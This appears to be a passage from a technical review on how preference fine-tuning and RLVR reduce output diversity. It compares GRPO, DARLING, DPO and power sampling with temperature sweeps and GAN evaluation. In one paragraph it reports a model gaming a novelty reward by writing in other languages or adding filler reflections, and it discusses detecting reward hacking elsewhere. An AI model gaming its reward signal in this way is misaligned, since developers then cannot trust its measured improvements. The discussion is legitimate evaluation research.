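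The GRPO results show that a score based on single answers can rise while variety falls. The win rate rose by 17 percentage points while the number of distinct answers fell by 61 per cent. With the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, GRPO reduced distinct answers from 2.95 to 2.31, but the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 91.7 to 94.6 per cent, so one measure of variety increased even though there were fewer distinct answers. Passaro and colleagues did not use two popular preference scores to detect reward hacking, because both judge images singly and would miss a model that draws nearly the same picture every time. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, cites a similar case from a study of AI agents, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the diversity of outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

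In RLVR, researchers often use pass@k as a set-level score. If c of n attempts at a problem were correct, the estimated chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Imagine one model that solves each problem on half of its attempts, and another that gives a single fixed answer to each problem and is right on half of them. Both have a pass@1 of 50 per cent, but their pass@16 is nearly 100 and 50 per cent.

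Li, Zhang and colleagues estimated pass@128 from 256 attempts per problem on four mathematics competitions. For Qwen3-4B-Base, GRPO raised pass@1 from 14.3 to 23.4 per cent but pass@128 only from 50.2 to 53.4 per cent. DARLING reached 26.9 per cent on pass@1 and 61.0 per cent on pass@128. On the hardest competition, GRPO raised pass@1 from 1.3 to 7.1 per cent, while pass@128 fell slightly, from 27.1 to 26.7 per cent.

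As Lanchantin and colleagues point out, a model can still maximise pass@k by repeating one correct answer. Rare successes also count for much more when k is large. A problem solved on two of 256 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.8 per cent and a pass@128 of 75 per cent. Some of those successes can be luck. Answers in AIME, one of the four competitions, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses would include the right one 12 per cent of the time.

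### What counts as different

A set-level score rewards whatever differences its features capture, whether or not they matter to anyone. The Inception Score, which Brock and colleagues used for BigGAN, is highest when a classifier assigns each image to a single class with near-total probability and the images cover all classes evenly. A generator that produced only one perfect image per class would get the top score, because the classifier's labels don't measure variety within a class.

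Language models have already exploited such a gap in training. Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced DARLING's classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other response. On mathematics problems, the policy raised this count by writing in other languages or adding reflections on how hard the problem was. Its single-attempt accuracy fell slightly below GRPO's. On chat requests, win rates held up, but the model gave only 3.59 distinct answers, compared with 5.49 with the classifier. The classifier also has limits. When asked to name one shop to buy a wallet from and leave out its reasoning, the untuned 70-billion-parameter model named Amazon four times. After DARLING, it named three different brands, one of them twice, but included its reasons despite the request.

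PacGAN has some protection against this, because its discriminator learns its own features and compares generated packs with a target, packs of real samples. It can therefore detect too much variation as easily as too little. DivPO, DARLING and the DreamSim bonus have no such target, so they always favor more difference, subject to quality. MMD uses the original model's output as its target.

Even studies that only measure variety disagree about what tuning removes. Karouzos and colleagues found that variety of wording held steady or rose during the tuning of Olmo 3, while variety of meaning fell. The tuned models' stories still counted as logically distinct on a third measure, which is based on whether responses contradict or imply one another. Shypula (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, reports nearly the opposite, that preference tuning reduces variety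 of syntax but preserves variety of meaning. Neither result refutes the other, because the studies used different models, tasks and definitions of meaning.

One safeguard is to evaluate with features not used in training. Passaro and colleagues left out comparisons that relied on an image encoder used in the reward, or on a closely related one. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) applies a stricter version of this test to stories by examining the emotional arc and the type of opening. Both became more uniform even after training with methods designed to preserve diversity. Earlier work had measured the success of these methods by wording and by distances between text embeddings. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training amplifies preferences hidden in the reward signal.

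*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) found another pattern that readers of a single story would miss. Eleven words, including Elias, Mara, lighthouse and clockmaker, accounted for repetition in 88.3 per cent of 20,000 stories that four current models wrote in response to five prompts. These words are uncommon in published fiction and in pretraining data, but they occur in preference data that all four models probably trained on.

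## Trading diversity for quality at sampling time

Users can often trade diversity for quality by changing a sampling setting, so a model whose samples are better but less varied than another's is not necessarily an improvement. For language models, the usual setting is the temperature, T. At each step, the model raises the probability of every possible next token to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, T = 0.5 changes them to 94 and 6 per cent, and T = 2 changes them to 67 and 33 per cent.

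### Text GANs and the temperature sweep

Language models normally train by maximum likelihood, predicting each next word of real text, but when they generate text, they continue their own words. Researchers suspected that this mismatch, called exposure bias, made samples incoherent. A GAN's generator trains on its own samples and so avoids the mismatch. From 2017, developers of text GANs reported better samples than maximum likelihood produced.

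*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that nearly all of these reports measured quality alone. In one popular test, a fixed network with random weights, called the oracle, generates the training text. A model's score is the average negative log-likelihood of its samples under the oracle, so lower is better.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
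| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL-GAN | 6.91 |
| Maximum likelihood, T = 1 | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, T = 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, T = 0.001 | 4.58 |

Lowering the temperature moved the maximum likelihood model from last place to first on this score. At T = 0.001 the model writes the same sequence every time, but the score does not penalise repetition across samples.

Caccia and colleagues proposed a temperature sweep instead, in which they sampled each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity to get a curve for each model rather than a single point. On the oracle's text, they measured diversity by the likelihood a model assigns to held-out text. On news articles, they measured quality by the samples' overlap with real articles (BLEU) and diversity by the samples' overlap with one another (Self-BLEU). They repeated the comparison with two scores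 based on separate language models. They also built their own text GAN from the best published ideas and tuned it with 300 trials, six times as many as they used for the maximum-likelihood model.

Maximum likelihood beat the GANs trained with reinforcement learning at every level of diversity, on both the oracle's text and the news articles. Only cooperative training, a related method, matched it, and only on the oracle's text. On the news articles, LeakGAN had a BLEU of 0.27 and a Self-BLEU of 0.51, while maximum likelihood at T = 0.8 had 0.32 and 0.41, so its samples were both better and more varied. SeqGAN had 0.09 and 0.27, so its samples were worse but more varied than those from maximum likelihood at T = 0.8, and comparing the two methods required the temperature sweep.

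The generator's entropy dropped as soon as adversarial training began, and the best GANs changed least from their maximum-likelihood starting point. BLEU is a weak measure of quality, since a model tuned to match the BLEU of real articles still produced incoherent sentences, but the other scores gave the same ranking. De Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (*Training language GANs from Scratch*, 2019) later narrowed the gap under the same sweep but did not close it.

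### BigGAN's truncation trick

Adjusting an image GAN's random input z at sampling time can trade diversity for quality, much as sharpening next-token probabilities does in a language model. Brock and colleagues trained BigGAN with inputs drawn from a bell curve. When sampling, they redrew any number in z whose size exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 2 replaces about 5 per cent of the numbers, a threshold of 0.5 about 62 per cent and a threshold of 0.04 about 97 per cent. As the threshold falls, the images improve individually but become more alike.

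As truncation increases, the Inception Score, which ignores variety within a class, keeps rising. FID improves a little at first, then gets much worse as variety disappears. BigGAN's best published scores at 128 by 128 pixels, an Inception Score of 166.5 and an FID of 7.4, relied on truncation. Before truncation, larger networks and other design changes had already raised the Inception Score from 52.5 to 99.

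Truncation does not work on every GAN. If z has 100 numbers, an untruncated draw has all of them between -0.5 and 0.5 about once in 10^42 attempts, so the generator has never trained on such inputs. Truncation worked on only 16 per cent of Brock and colleagues' models and produced visible artefacts in the others. A penalty that makes the generator respond more smoothly to z raised the share to 60 per cent.

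### The same test for preference fine-tuning

To test whether tuning improved a model, we can likewise compare its responses with the starting model's at the same level of diversity. If the tuned model's responses are no better, tuning has only traded diversity for quality in a way that changing the starting model's sampling settings already allowed.

In theory the answer depends on the reward. Suppose first that temperature acts on whole responses. Sampling from the reference model then gives

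π_T(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1/T)

while the optimum of preference fine-tuning is π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), rescaled. The two are identical if

r(y) = β · (1/T − 1) · log π_ref(y) + constant

so tuning amounts to a lower temperature when the reward only measures how probable a response already was. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove this for a reward equal to the log-probability itself. The typicality bias that Zhang, Yu and colleagues found in human ratings would add a term of this form to the reward.

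The table compares a temperature of one half with two possible rewards, both at β = 0.1. The first reward is 0.092 for answer A, 0.041 for B and 0 for C. The second is 0.03 for A, 0 for B and 0.224 for C.

| Answer | Starting model | T = 0.5 | Tuned on first reward | Tuned on second reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 65.8% | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| B | 30% | 23.7% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| C | 20% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 65.8% |

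Lowering the temperature could achieve everything that tuning on the first reward does. Tuning on the second reward produces the same three percentages in a different order, so the tuned model is exactly as varied as the starting model at T = 0.5, but its average second reward is 0.155 instead of 0.043. No temperature could achieve this, because temperature never changes which answer is most likely. Even at an infinite temperature, C would get only a third of the probability.

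Lowering the temperature can also make responses worse. Tomihari and Sato show that as 1/T increases, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between reward and log-probability. In the example, this covariance is negative because the second reward is highest for the least likely answer, so moving from T = 1 to T = 0.5 lowers the average from 0.060 to 0.043. As an extreme case, they sharpened the output of a randomly initialised network. The text became more probable under the network, but the network still solved no mathematics problems.

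### Temperature per token and per response

In practice, temperature acts on one token at a time, which gives a different distribution. Caccia and colleagues noted the difference in 2018, and Karan and Du (2025) proved it for language models in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Suppose a model begins its response with "a" 40 per cent of the time and "b" 60 per cent. Only one continuation can follow "a", while two equally likely ones can follow "b".

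| Response | T = 1 | T = 0.5 on whole responses | T = 0.5 on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then its only continuation | 40% | 47.1% | 30.8% |
| b, first continuation | 30% | 26.5% | 34.6% |
| b, second continuation | 30% | 26.5% | 34.6% |

In this example, sharpening each token makes the most probable response the least probable, because the choice of first token depends on the total probability of the responses that begin with it, however many there are. This is not always a fault. If the two continuations after "b" are different wordings of one idea, that idea is the more common one, and sharpening whole responses makes it less likely because its probability is split between two wordings.

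The difference between whole-response and per-token temperature matters for soft preference learning, Slocum and colleagues' method of weighting entropy separately from the rest of the KL penalty. Its optimum equals the DPO optimum at a whole-response temperature of α/β, where α is the entropy weight. In theory, the method therefore learns nothing more from the preferences than DPO does, and any advantage over DPO with ordinary per-token temperature must come from applying the temperature to whole responses.

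Soft preference learning traded quality for diversity better than raising DPO's sampling temperature did. The experiment varied the entropy weight in soft preference learning and the token temperature in DPO, from 1 to 1.5. Soft preference learning had the better curve on all nine combinations of three quality measures and three diversity measures. It also beat top-p, top-k and min-p sampling, which exclude unlikely tokens, on six of the nine. On the hardest school mathematics problems, it solved as many in 106 attempts as DPO with a raised temperature solved in 128. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

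All of these comparisons start from the DPO model. They show that adjusting its ordinary temperature setting is a poor way to recover variety, but they don't show whether the DPO model is better than the model before tuning.

### Does temperature still work after tuning?

According to *Generative AI mode collapse*, tuning makes the temperature setting useless because the distribution is the same at all temperatures. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) partly supports this with measurements of the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token, or roughly the number of plausible next tokens. In Llama models, alignment reduced this number by a factor of two to five overall, and sometimes from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. With so few plausible tokens left, the choice of sampling method makes less difference.

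But temperature still affects a tuned model's diversity. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) reports that raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 significantly increased diversity under every alignment method tested, including DPO and PPO. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 increased an RLVR-tuned model's entropy on one set of mathematics problems from 0.22 to 0.47, which matched the base model's entropy at 0.6.

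The more serious problem is that a higher temperature also makes unsuitable tokens more likely. Suppose a tuned model gives one token a 99.9 per cent probability and spreads the remaining 0.1 per cent evenly over 1,000 unsuitable tokens. At T = 1.5 it picks an unsuitable token 9 per cent of the time, and at T = 2 half the time. The text becomes incoherent before its ideas begin to vary. Slocum and colleagues' DPO model behaved much like this. At T = 1, two of its stories about a doctor both featured a Dr. Amelia. At T = 1.4 the names varied more, but one story turned into fragments of computer code.

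*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) found a similar limit in language models that play games. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.3 steadily widened the base model's choice of moves but did not restore meaningful variety after supervised fine-tuning. So matching two models on entropy per token does not guarantee that they behave with equal variety. A fair comparison has to match them on the kind of variety that matters for the task.

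### Power sampling against reinforcement learning

The most direct attempts to replace tuning with sampling come from RLVR. Karan and Du sampled from base models in proportion to the fourth power of each whole response's probability, a temperature of one quarter. Nobody can do this exactly, so they used a standard approximation, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm:

1. The model extends the response by a block of 192 tokens at a token temperature of one quarter.
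2. The algorithm picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything after it.
3. It keeps the new version with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two versions' probabilities, raised to the fourth power, with a correction for how easily the model proposes each.
4. After ten such attempts, it moves on to the next block.

The procedure uses no reward or training, but it generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The reinforcement learning row is for the model trained with GRPO on mathematics problems.

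| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) | AlpacaEval (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% | 1.61 |
| Low token temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% | 2.09 |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% | 2.88 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% | 2.38 |

On MATH500, a low temperature alone recovers 67 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning, and power sampling recovers 87 per cent. Power sampling also solved more problems than the GRPO model when both had several attempts. Its wins outside mathematics are weaker evidence because GRPO had trained only on mathematics. The chat results therefore do not show how power sampling would compare with preference fine-tuning. For one of the other two models, GRPO barely improved mathematics and reduced programming accuracy from 21.3 to 13.4 per cent, which made GRPO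 easy to beat.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, reproduced the main result with a faster approximation. When they sampled at a low temperature from a model already tuned with GRPO, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 49.2 to 41.2 per cent, which suggests that tuning had already produced the gains available from sharpening.

### Rebuttals from 2026

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that these samplers do not reach the power distribution at realistic computing budgets and instead work mostly by keeping the most likely responses they find. A simpler method, which copies the 4 most likely of 16 partial responses every 64 tokens, scored 70.0 per cent on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6 per cent for a power sampler and 63.1 per cent for sampling at a low token temperature.

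Talwar and colleagues then fine-tuned models to match the power distribution closely. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short answers, because shorter responses usually have higher probability. The earlier samplers had avoided this only because they failed to converge. The instruction-tuned version, which already had sensible response lengths, reached 78.4 per cent, up from 75.4 per cent at a low temperature.

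*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) offers a second rebuttal, based on harder problems. On 120 problems from the AIME competition, GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. On the 2025 problems, the GRPO model reached 22.9 per cent, while power sampling reached 13.8 per cent, hardly more than the 13.3 per cent from always choosing the most likely token. On the easier MATH-500, power sampling gained 2.4 points and GRPO 13.3. The results differ from Karan and Du's partly because the baseline here already used a temperature of 0.6.

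To find where the rest of the gain came from, Zhang, Lu and colleagues generated each response with the base model but substituted the GRPO model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This happened at about 4 per cent of positions and raised accuracy to 18.4 per cent, or 90.5 per cent of the gain. Much of the gain depended on the first word. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the GRPO model did, was enough to reach 13.2 per cent. Another run kept that opening but used the base model's own most likely token at the positions where the two differed, and accuracy reached only 14.7 per cent. Training therefore improved accuracy mainly by changing which token was most likely, as the second reward does in the three-answer example. Committing to the base model's most likely token explains little of the improvement.

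The borrowed tokens also improved the trade-off between accuracy and coverage. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5 per cent, compared with 61.4 per cent for the GRPO model. A mixture of whole responses from the two models, chosen to match the combination's single-attempt accuracy, solved 61.5 per cent. The combination runs both models at every step, so it is more useful for diagnosis than for saving computing power.

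### Where the GAN verdict carries over

Evidence from preference fine-tuning itself is thinner, partly because many studies measure each model at a single sampling setting. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), for instance, found that the base version of Llama-3-8B was 3.15 times as diverse as the aligned version, while the aligned version's quality was 5.95 times as high. With one point per model, the two could lie on the same quality-diversity curve or on different ones. Ordinary changes of setting may also be too small to close the diversity gap between such models. Karouzos and colleagues found that moving Olmo 3's base model from its recommended settings to the ones they used for all models reduced its semantic diversity by 11 per cent, compared with a 62 per cent reduction after supervised fine-tuning on the Think line.

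Full temperature sweeps are becoming more common. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) uses temperatures from 0 to 2 and summarises each curve by the area of the diversity-quality plane it dominates. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports that its diversity-aware method beat the baseline across the temperatures tested. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) also includes the pretrained model. It trains models to cover the range of valid answers, and this extended the best available trade-off between diversity and validity in eight of nine settings. That is evidence that training can improve the curve itself, although the method is not standard RLHF or DPO.

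In image generation, researchers often compare a tuned model with best-of-n sampling from its starting model. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) does this with up to 128 images per prompt and uses the same reward to select and evaluate them. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) cites a comparison in which the gains from reinforcement learning shrank or reversed when n was large. Unlike a temperature setting, best-of-n uses the reward, so it can pick out an answer to which the starting model gives low probability, if that answer is among the n samples. When best-of-n wins, it therefore shows that the information in the reward was useful but training was an inefficient way to apply it.

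The temperature sweep therefore applies fully to preference fine-tuning, provided that it includes the starting model and measures a relevant kind of diversity. The negative result for text GANs applies only in part, because their discriminators learned about quality only from the same text as the maximum-likelihood models. Human preferences and answer checkers can supply information that the starting model's probabilities lack. If they only favour answers that are already likely under the starting model, lowering the temperature may work as well as tuning. But lowering the temperature cannot make a good answer the most likely one if the starting model gives a worse answer higher probability.
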